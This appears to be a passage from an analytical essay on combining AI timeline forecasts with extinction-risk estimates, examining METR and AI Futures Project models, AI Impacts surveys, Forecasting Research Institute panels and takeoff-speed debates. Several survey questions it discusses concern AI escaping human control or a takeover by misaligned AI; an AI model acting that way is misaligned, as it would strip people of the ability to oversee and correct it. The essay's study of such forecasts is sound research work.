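The arrival date is sensitive to the model's inputs. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures the time horizons, counts 33 parameters in that model. One of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Given the risks in this section's first table, that delay would lower the risk from 30% to 5%.

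### How the 2026 versions handle the link

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, than they had before. They added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

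Kokotajlo's simple version of the programming method starts from a speed-up of 2 times, sets the required speed-up at 20 times, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates in the full model, but the project's members still disagreed widely after making their own adjustments. Their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

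The same AI Futures Project update slowed the simulated takeoffs somewhat, because the model now requires developers to train a new system before they can benefit from better software. The update also shows how to change a timeline without losing its link to takeoff. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. He then reweighted the runs to match, so that those with an automated coder before January 2030 count for about six-sevenths as much as before, and those in which it comes after January 2035 count for nearly twice as much.

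Each run keeps its own takeoff, so if runs with later arrival dates tend to have slower takeoffs, the new weights make slow takeoffs more likely overall. In December 2025 Lifland had instead adjusted the two results separately. He moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and he raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of it from 43% to 60%. Those figures don't show how likely he thought a fast takeoff would be if the automated coder came early.

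The latest update, from November 2026, takes account of a surprising estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and keeps only the simulation runs that match this figure. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, was February 2027.

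Requiring AI to have been speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, as well as 1.7 times by November, moved the predicted dates later. Most runs that reach 1.7 by November rise more steeply than that, so the extra condition selects the more gradual ones. Filtering runs this way updates the whole chain of predictions at once, because each remaining run includes its own takeoff.

Here, though, the filter relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Even the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have reached it. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but haven't settled on why. If its structure is at fault, the runs that pass the filter may match the observation for the wrong reasons, and their takeoffs deserve less trust. Simpler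 extrapolations in the same update mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. An AI that good could almost certainly replace AI researchers too, so their forecasts imply a chance of takeoff given an early date. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives before 2028, the chance that the more general AI also arrives before 2028 should be at least 35% to 65%.

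The blogger thezvi is less confident. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments chose to slow development. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and since August the project has forecast how AI would develop if it advanced as fast as technically feasible. Putting these dates into the arrival-date formula therefore gives the risk in a world without such a slowdown. To get the overall risk, an analyst also needs the chance of a slowdown, a timeline for the world in which it happens, and the risk at each date in that world.

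## Surveys that ask about extinction given human-level AI

The arrival-date formula requires a forecaster's risk estimate for each possible date, which the largest surveys of AI researchers don't collect. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and asked for a single number to cover every date. Some questions were about the chance that AI causes something like human extinction, and another was about the chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists at some point.

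The 5% estimate comes from several survey questions, which don't all describe the same event. News reports tend to summarize the results as researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### The four questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in a journal in 2025 and reports survey answers from October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Their answers are three years old and a newer wave has superseded them, but they still show how much the wording of the questions matters.

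All respondents received a question about long-run impact, in which they had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version was about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version replaced AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The third added a 100-year limit to the general version.

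| 2023 question | Supposes HLMI? | Deadline | Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run impact | Yes | None | Extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | No | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | No | None | The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
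| 100 years | No | 100 years | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean was 9% for the question about long-run impact. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the wording, reports a mean of 16.2% for the general question. Both means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one form of it. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a higher median, 10% instead of 5%. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the answers seem to cluster at round numbers. With such clustering, the median is 5% when 47% of people say 10% or more, and it jumps to 10% when 51% do. In groups of this size, that gap of four percentage points could well be chance.

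The gap between the two means is harder to dismiss, because assuming that HLMI exists should raise the estimated risk, or at least not lower it. The mean was 9% with that assumption and 16.2% without it. If both questions were about the same outcome, someone who gave those two answers would have to think AI more likely to destroy humanity if it never reached human level than if it did.

One explanation is the format. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to leave room for the other four, while someone asked only about extinction doesn't have to think about them. The questions may also cover different outcomes. Somebody who expects AI systems to run the world kindly might count that as severe disempowerment in one question but as a good result in the other. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says it isn't clear which disasters respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may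 account for only a small part of their answers. Whatever the explanation, a change of wording moved the mean by seven points in the wrong direction. So an analyst comparing a conditional question from one survey with an unconditional question from another can't assume that the condition explains the difference.

AI Impacts argues that it can combine the three extinction questions. Someone who gives extinction at least a 5% chance within 100 years must give it at least 5% over all time, and someone who gives at least 5% to extinction from loss of control must give at least 5% to extinction from AI in general. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the typical researcher's answer to the general question should also be at least 5%. This argument is sound, but AI Impacts also cites the long-run question as a fourth result that agrees, and the same logic doesn't apply to that question.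 A respondent who gives a 5% risk of catastrophe if HLMI exists, and an 80% chance that it ever will, puts the overall chance of catastrophe from HLMI at only 4%.

### The newer answers

AI Impacts collected its next survey responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

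The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2047 to 2042. On the general extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, the 1,489 people who answered gave a mean of 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled mostly because of the round-number effect again. In 2023, about 47% of answers to the three questions together were 10% or more. That share then rose to 51%, a difference of only four or five people in every hundred, which was enough to move the median to 10%. The mean rose by about two percentage points, which is a better guide to how much opinion changed. Some of that rise may be due to who replied, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

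The newer figures are also dated, because respondents answered more than 18 months before publication. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

### From a conditional answer to an overall one

For one person, the conversion follows from the rules of probability:

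P(AI catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe | HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe | no HLMI)

Analysts often drop the second part because they assume that AI below human level is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That assumption may be reasonable, but someone who worries about AI-designed viruses might reject it.

For a group, the analyst should again keep each person's answers together. Suppose three respondents estimate the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 and the chance of catastrophe if it does.

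| | AI arrives by 2050 | Catastrophe if it does | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First respondent | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Second respondent | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Third respondent | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Mean | 53.3% | 17.3% | 13.8% |

The mean of their overall estimates is 13.8%. The product of the two means is lower, at 9.2%, because the person most confident of early arrival is also the most worried about it. The product of the two medians is 5%.

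If the same six numbers are paired differently, so that the respondents answer 90% and 10%, 50% and 2%, and 20% and 40%, their overall estimates are 9%, 1% and 8%. The mean drops to 6% and the median rises from 5% to 8%. The means and medians of the separate questions don't change, and neither do their products of 9.2% and 5%, so anyone who has only the published summary of each question can't tell the two groups apart.

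If the analyst trusts the three respondents in the original group equally, the probability of catastrophe given arrival by 2050 is 13.8% ÷ 53.3%, or about 26%. The plain mean of their conditional answers is 17.3%. The 26% is higher because the analyst would give the first respondent more weight after arrival by 2050, just as the pessimist gained weight after the first event in the earlier example. A reported mean of "risk given HLMI" is an average of respondents' answers, so it can differ from the risk that the pooled forecast implies.

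As in the arrival-date formula, the deadline of 2050 applies only to AI's arrival, and the catastrophe can come later.

### Why the AI Impacts answers resist conversion

Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave both a timeline for HLMI and an answer about its long-run impact, so an analyst with the individual answers could match them. But the impact question is conditional on HLMI existing at some point. To get an unconditional probability, the analyst would have to multiply each answer by the chance that HLMI ever exists, which AI Impacts didn't ask for. According to AI Impacts' page on the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and half gave its chances of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years.

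Multiplying the mean risk of 9% by the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 does not give a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe from HLMI arriving by then. The result, 4.5%, is a product of averages, and it assumes that early HLMI would be exactly as dangerous as HLMI in general.

The timeline estimates are also conditional, because respondents had to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". This excludes a war that destroys the chip industry, for example, but may or may not exclude a treaty that stops AI research. Respondents also had to judge when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. A fully unconditional figure would need to include the probability of a disruption and the probability that developers build HLMI once it is feasible.

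Small changes in the timing question also change the answers a lot. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among people who gave years for fixed probabilities and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. When AI Impacts asked another group when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, the 50% date was 2116. In the newer wave it was 2098, still 56 years after the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why this gap exists, given that a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

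AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the distribution instead of one median date. Its suggested summary is a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible. If someone puts the risk at 10% whatever the arrival date, then under these combined forecasts, AI that arrives by 2048 contributes 2 percentage points to her total risk. The 2023 forecast for HLMI alone gives a 50% chance by 2047, so AI that arrives by then contributes 5 points, even though her view of the danger is the same.

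### The date each respondent has in mind

Respondents imagine different worlds when a question says "given HLMI". Someone who expects HLMI in 2032 probably imagines a system built by today's companies with methods similar to today's. Someone who expects it in 2090 has to imagine a world that has had decades to prepare or decline. Unless the question fixes the date, each respondent's answer averages the risk over possible dates, weighted by how likely they think each date is.

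Suppose two people both put the risk at 30% if AI arrives by 2040, 10% if it arrives between 2041 and 2070, and 4% if it arrives later. Both are sure that it will arrive eventually, but the first gives the three periods chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the second gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expects AI early | Expects AI late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If AI arrives at some point | 21.4% | 8.4% |
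| If AI arrives by 2070 | 23.3% | 15% |
| If AI arrives between 2041 and 2070 | 10% | 10% |

A survey with only the first question would make the early forecaster look two and a half times as pessimistic about AI.

The second row is like the question in Open Philanthropy's competition, which was about catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Setting a latest date excludes scenarios where AI arrives later, which brings the two answers closer together. They still differ because the two people have different expectations about when AI would arrive before 2070. Only a narrow period removes the difference, and even the third question removes it completely only because the risk in this example is the same throughout the period.

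Respondents also make their own assumptions about takeoff speed. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans in every profession would exist two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would exist after 30 years. Some respondents were therefore imagining a sudden change when they answered the impact question, and others a slow one.

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If people carried their timelines into the impact question, their conditional risk estimates should have risen, other things equal. By the end of 2024 the date was another five years earlier, and this time the mean for the general extinction question rose slightly. Both the sample and AI itself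 changed between waves, so these movements can't show that the date is irrelevant, but they do count against the simple view that shorter timelines raise everyone's risk estimate.

The two ways of asking about dates would allow a cleaner test. AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the two groups should have had the same beliefs on average, yet one group gave dates twice as far away as the other's. If people rely on the date they gave when they judge the impact of HLMI, the group with the nearer dates should report more risk. If both groups report the same risk, the dates people give may have little to do with the futures they imagine when they judge that impact.

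### Questions with a deadline

Other researchers ask how likely a catastrophe is by a given date, without assuming that advanced AI arrives, so each answer depends partly on when the respondent expects advanced AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

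These figures look much lower than the AI Impacts ones, but the question here has a deadline earlier than 100 years from 2023 and covers only extinction, not disempowerment. The respondents also took part in a different kind of exercise. The 5% in the AI Impacts results falls well within the 95% interval around the AI experts' 3%, which is about 0.5% to 10%.

A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports a survey of 44 people, similarly wondered why its results differed from earlier published estimates, many of them from people at the same organisations. One possibility the commenter suggested was that many earlier estimates covered only a limited period, such as the next 100 years, and that people may have doubted transformative AI would arrive within that period. If so, people could have given both sets of estimates without changing their minds.

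In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe by three deadlines. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population.

| Median answer | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
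| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Unlike a single number, these answers show that the forecasters place most of the risk after 2030, but not how dangerous they think AI would be if it arrived by a certain date. A median of 0.3% by 2030 could come from people who think advanced AI is very unlikely before then, or from people who expect it by then and think it is fairly safe.

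The institute also asked its forecasters to assume rapid AI progress, and their probabilities roughly doubled. Their estimates for rapid and slower progress must differ by more than that, because the original answers already included some chance of rapid progress. For example, a forecaster might give an overall risk of 5%, a risk of 10% if progress is rapid, and a 25% chance of rapid progress. Rapid progress then accounts for 2.5 points of her total. The other 2.5 points are spread over the remaining 75% of cases, so her risk under slower progress is 3.3%, a third of her risk under rapid progress. If she gave rapid progress a 50% chance, it would account for all 5 points, leaving no risk under slower progress.

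Estimates with the same deadline still aren't comparable if they define the outcome differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The panel's estimate was 0.3% by 2030, but for a much larger event. A catastrophe in the 2026 study could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, while the panel's threshold was 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

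### A date that depends on a condition

Arrival dates can also be quoted without their conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that the panel gave in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute then asked when this would happen if it did, and the experts' median date was 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

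It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, especially since the institute's own heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without mentioning the condition. But the 50% applies only to the cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. Someone whose answers matched the expert medians would give these overall chances:

| Date | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
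| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so her unconditional median is about 2057. This figure is only rough for the experts as a group, because it comes from multiplying medians. Experts who give AGI a low chance this century may also expect it later if it comes, and we would need the individual answers to check.

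Reading the conditional date as an unconditional one would inflate a risk estimate. If AGI by 2050 carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, an analyst who made this mistake would add 10 percentage points to the total, but the panel's answers support adding only 8.

The forecast is also about what the panelists will say. A panelist might believe that AGI will exist in 2045 but that her colleagues will argue about it until 2055. The institute had trouble with a similar question in an earlier report, where it presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. It reworded the result after criticism, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say the rapid scenario was the closest match. That share can differ from the scenario's probability, because an expert could be certain that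 a quarter of the panel would choose the scenario while also being certain that they would be wrong.

The panel's median date for AGI, even assuming AGI arrives this century, is also eight years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, although AGI, as defined, is the easier target and should come first. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI must also do physical work, and must do its work more cheaply than people. The panel had to forecast a product on sale and a majority verdict, while the AI Impacts respondents had only to forecast when HLMI would be feasible, which may explain some of the difference.

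At least part of the panel's timeline can be checked. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the panel had finished answering. One measurement can't settle when AGI will arrive, but this one suggests that the experts may be underestimating the pace of progress.

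### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them reflected the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

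A conditional question is legitimate, since a person who thinks HLMI is impossible can still say what would happen if it existed. Dietterich's worry applies better to how people use the answers. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* attached the 5% to AI becoming smarter than humans, a condition that appears in none of the three extinction questions. A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and take the answer to the long-run question as the overall chance of disaster, ignoring doubts about HLMI.

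The assumption of HLMI can't explain the alarming results. Only one of the four questions includes it, and that question had the smallest share of people giving 10% or more and the lowest mean among the questions whose means can be compared. The answers to the general extinction question, which doesn't include the assumption, are more worrying.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask about it. AI Impacts adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried, and that even uncertain guesses can refute this. It also responds to the criticism that worried people were more willing to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median risk was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines.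 This is good evidence that a small group of activists didn't create the result, but weaker evidence about the mean, because a median can stay at 5% while the number of very high answers changes a lot.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part in the survey, complained that the scenarios didn't make clear what the AI could do or when it would be able to do it. Grace's reply doesn't address this. It doesn't need to if the survey is only meant to find out whether researchers are worried, but anyone using the numbers in a risk model needs to know which date and which kind of AI they refer to.

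Dietterich also complained that most respondents weren't carrying out a careful risk analysis and didn't have to defend their answers. AI Impacts largely agrees. It calls the answers rough estimates and says they are often a better reason for further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. But it argues that policymakers have to rely on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

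It is still unclear how rough these estimates are. Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for extinction probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole percentage would say 0% or 1%, but many respondents said 10% or more. AI Impacts also notes that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who hadn't. This makes a millionfold error unlikely for most respondents, but the experiment would have to be repeated with AI researchers to find out how much their answers depend on the format.

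## What surveys show about how these beliefs go together

A researcher needs each person's timeline and risk estimate to find out whether the people who expect AI soonest are also the most worried about it. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction risks, collected both from attendees in February. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers shared, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

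The correlation between the AGI year and the risk was −0.25, so people who gave later dates tended to give lower risks. In a linear model, either answer accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other (the square of −0.25).

Respondents' AGI dates explain very little of the variation in their risk estimates. The estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, so guessing 34% for everyone would typically be wrong by about that much. Adjusting each guess for the person's AGI date would only reduce the error to 23.4 points. A respondent whose date was one standard deviation (roughly four years) earlier than average would, on average, give a risk about 6 points higher.

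With 59 people, even this weak link could be a fluke. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)] = −0.255, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(59 − 3) = 0.134

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.01, so the answers are compatible with a moderate link or with none.

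Differences in how respondents read the questions may have made the measured correlation of −0.25 weaker than the true one. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because they thought robots were the hard part. The middle half of the dates ran only from 2031 to 2036, so opinions about robots could account for much of the variation. The risk question included causes other than AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. If 70% of the variance in each answer reflected the belief being measured and the rest was unrelated noise, the correlation between the underlying beliefs would be −0.25 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.36.

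The attendees' views on funding suggest that timing matters more for misaligned AI than for risk in general. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

### Who was invited

Several people criticised the choice of attendees when the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One said the organisers had selected heavily for a particular set of views that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The same critic said widely read memos had promoted some of those views to attendees before the event. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for certain beliefs, but thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before they read the memos. Another critic listed five other schools of thought, including academic machine learning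 and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

A third critic pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. This affects the correlation between dates and risk as well as the averages. If everyone in a group gives nearly the same date, the dates can't explain much of the variation in risk, even if the two are closely linked in a wider population. Statisticians call this range restriction. If dates were twice as spread out in the wider population, and each extra year had the same average effect on risk, a correlation of −0.25 among the attendees would correspond to about −0.46 there.

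This correction should not be extended very far. One commenter read a graph from the 2023 AI Impacts survey as showing that the middle half of answers about full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Among the Summit attendees, risk estimates were about 1.6 points lower for each year later that they expected AGI. Over 75 years that would be a fall of 120 points, which is impossible, so the relationship must flatten out somewhere. The Summit survey can't show where, because nearly all of its respondents expected AGI by 2045.

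Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated beliefs. Suppose 50 of 100 people expect AGI early and 50 expect it late, and half of each group is worried, so dates and worry are unrelated. A meeting then invites everyone who expects AGI early or is worried, since either is a reason to work on the problem. This leaves out only the 25 unworried people with late dates. Among the 75 who attend, half of those with early dates are worried, compared with all of those with late dates, so later dates seem to go with more worry. If the Summit drew people in this way, the true link between early dates and high risk is stronger than −0.25 suggests.

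Two groups can also expect AGI at about the same time and still differ greatly about extinction. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July. Their median date for AGI-like systems was 2032, a year earlier than the Summit's median. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, yet most put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. The Summit's 25% includes disempowerment and causes other than AI, so the two aren't directly comparable, but early dates didn't lead most of the practitioners to expect extinction.

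Tkeshelashvili and colleagues share only aggregated data, so other researchers can't calculate how the answers about dates and risk are related. They did compare each person's answers to another pair of questions. Of the 56 people who answered both, 61% thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was at least as likely as the maximum risk they considered acceptable. The same comparison for dates and risk would show whether the practitioners who gave the earliest dates were the most worried.

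Surveys also differ in what they mean by "timelines". Field asked when people *should* build AGI, and reports that those who preferred shorter timelines were less concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly (3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). It is unsurprising that people who consider AI easy to control want it sooner. The finding looks like the reverse of the Summit result, but the two don't conflict, because Field's question did not measure when people expect AGI.

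Field also asked whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreement was highly correlated with other beliefs about AI, but the statement combines a date with a judgment about how much to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 could disagree because she thinks preparing for it will take 50 years.

### A general factor of doom

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that many people's answers about AI are too closely linked. His suspicion began with a survey of climate experts, in which those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet. This seemed backwards to him, because people who think the current plan is failing should be more interested in alternatives. He guessed that each expert based every answer on an overall sense of how bad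 the situation was.

He listed nine questions on which AI safety researchers might be doing the same:

- how soon AGI will arrive
- how abrupt the takeoff will be
- whether a slightly wrong set of values would be much worse than the right one
- how hard it is to teach values to an AI
- how hard it is to make an AGI accept correction
- whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones
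- how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment
- how hard it is to design good governance of AI research
- how hard it is to enforce it

Some of these answers should be related, but he thought it would be surprising if all of them were. He proposed that people instead answer each question separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the chance of disaster.

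The climate result has other explanations. A commenter suggested that experts who want deep emissions cuts see geoengineering as a rival policy, because the cuts matter less if it works well. Their opposition would then come from a policy preference rather than general pessimism. Another commenter quoted the climate study's prediction that support for geoengineering would grow as more experts saw or expected damage in their home countries. If pessimism alone produced opposition, more damage should reduce support.

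Heninger proposed testing for a general factor by asking people questions that all bear on disaster but have no obvious connection with one another. His climate examples included how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. Someone with a detailed model of the climate has little reason to give alarming answers to both, so a correlation between the answers would suggest that a common mood influences them.

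He had no such data for AI safety researchers, but he did check three pairs of questions from the 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. He compared:

- the chance of technological progress becoming ten times faster within two years of human-level AI, and the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance
- the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI within 20 years
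- the chance of extinction from losing control of AI, and the chance of human-level AI within ten years

None of the pairs looked correlated. Heninger wasn't sure whether this meant that the researchers had several detailed models or lacked even a simple one. The scatter plots are weak evidence that the answers were unrelated, because a correlation as small as the Summit's is hard to see by eye. The third pair is close to the one the Summit organisers measured, so its correlation coefficient would be worth calculating.

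The Summit result limits how much a shared mood could have influenced answers in that group. If the mood is the only thing linking two answers, the correlation between them equals the first answer's correlation with the mood multiplied by the second's. A correlation with a magnitude of 0.25 could arise if each answer's correlation with the mood had a magnitude of 0.5. The mood would then explain a quarter of the variance in each answer, and the rest would have other sources. In a group with more varied views, the mood might explain more.

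### Reasons to expect a link

Kokotajlo, replying to Heninger, said that timelines, takeoff speed and the probability of doom should be heavily correlated, and he was surprised that people's views on them weren't more correlated. He argued that timelines and takeoff speed both depend on how difficult AGI is to build. If training it takes only a little more computing power than today's systems use, AGI will arrive soon and the remaining progress will be fast. If it takes vastly more, AGI will arrive later and more gradually. Early arrival and a fast takeoff both raise the risk because they leave people less time.

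An argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expects a slow takeoff because somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds the real thing, and that version will already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. In a slow takeoff, AI therefore has large effects before superintelligence exists, including faster AI research, which brings AGI sooner. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which describes Davidson's model, likewise reports that timelines become shorter once the model includes the work done by AI systems weaker than AGI.

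Kokotajlo accepts this effect but thinks that differences in difficulty outweigh it. The two claims are compatible, as these invented scenarios show:

| How hard AGI is to build | Path | Length of takeoff | AGI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Abrupt | 1 year | 2032 |
| Easy | Smooth | 2 years | 2030 |
| Hard | Abrupt | 4 years | 2055 |
| Hard | Smooth | 8 years | 2048 |

For any given difficulty, the longer takeoff brings AGI sooner, as Christiano argues. But across all four scenarios, longer takeoffs go with later dates (correlation 0.68). A forecaster who doesn't know how hard AGI is to build should therefore expect a faster takeoff if AGI comes early, even if she accepts Christiano's argument.

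Yudkowsky made a related complaint about the claim that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large impact at a later date, and that it comes sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

The word "slow" is also ambiguous. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that people use it for a smooth takeoff, which may take less calendar time than an abrupt one. If early AGI goes with a takeoff that is both smooth and short, respondents who read "slow" as "smooth" might link early AGI to a slow takeoff, while those who read it as "long" might link early AGI to a fast one, and their survey answers could partly cancel out.

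Some people think early AGI could be safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the strongest case its authors could make for this view, which they discuss in connection with OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The case is that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer, that it is more likely if AGI comes early, and that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. McAleese's hardware overhang would help make takeoff faster if AGI came late, because AGI could then spread rapidly on hardware that was already abundant.

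People disagree about whether a slow takeoff reduces risk. One forum commenter thought it would let researchers solve technical problems by trial and error, but would also increase the economic pressure to deploy unsafe systems. The commenter tentatively concluded that long timelines with a fast takeoff would be safest, whereas the other proposal favors short timelines with a slow takeoff.

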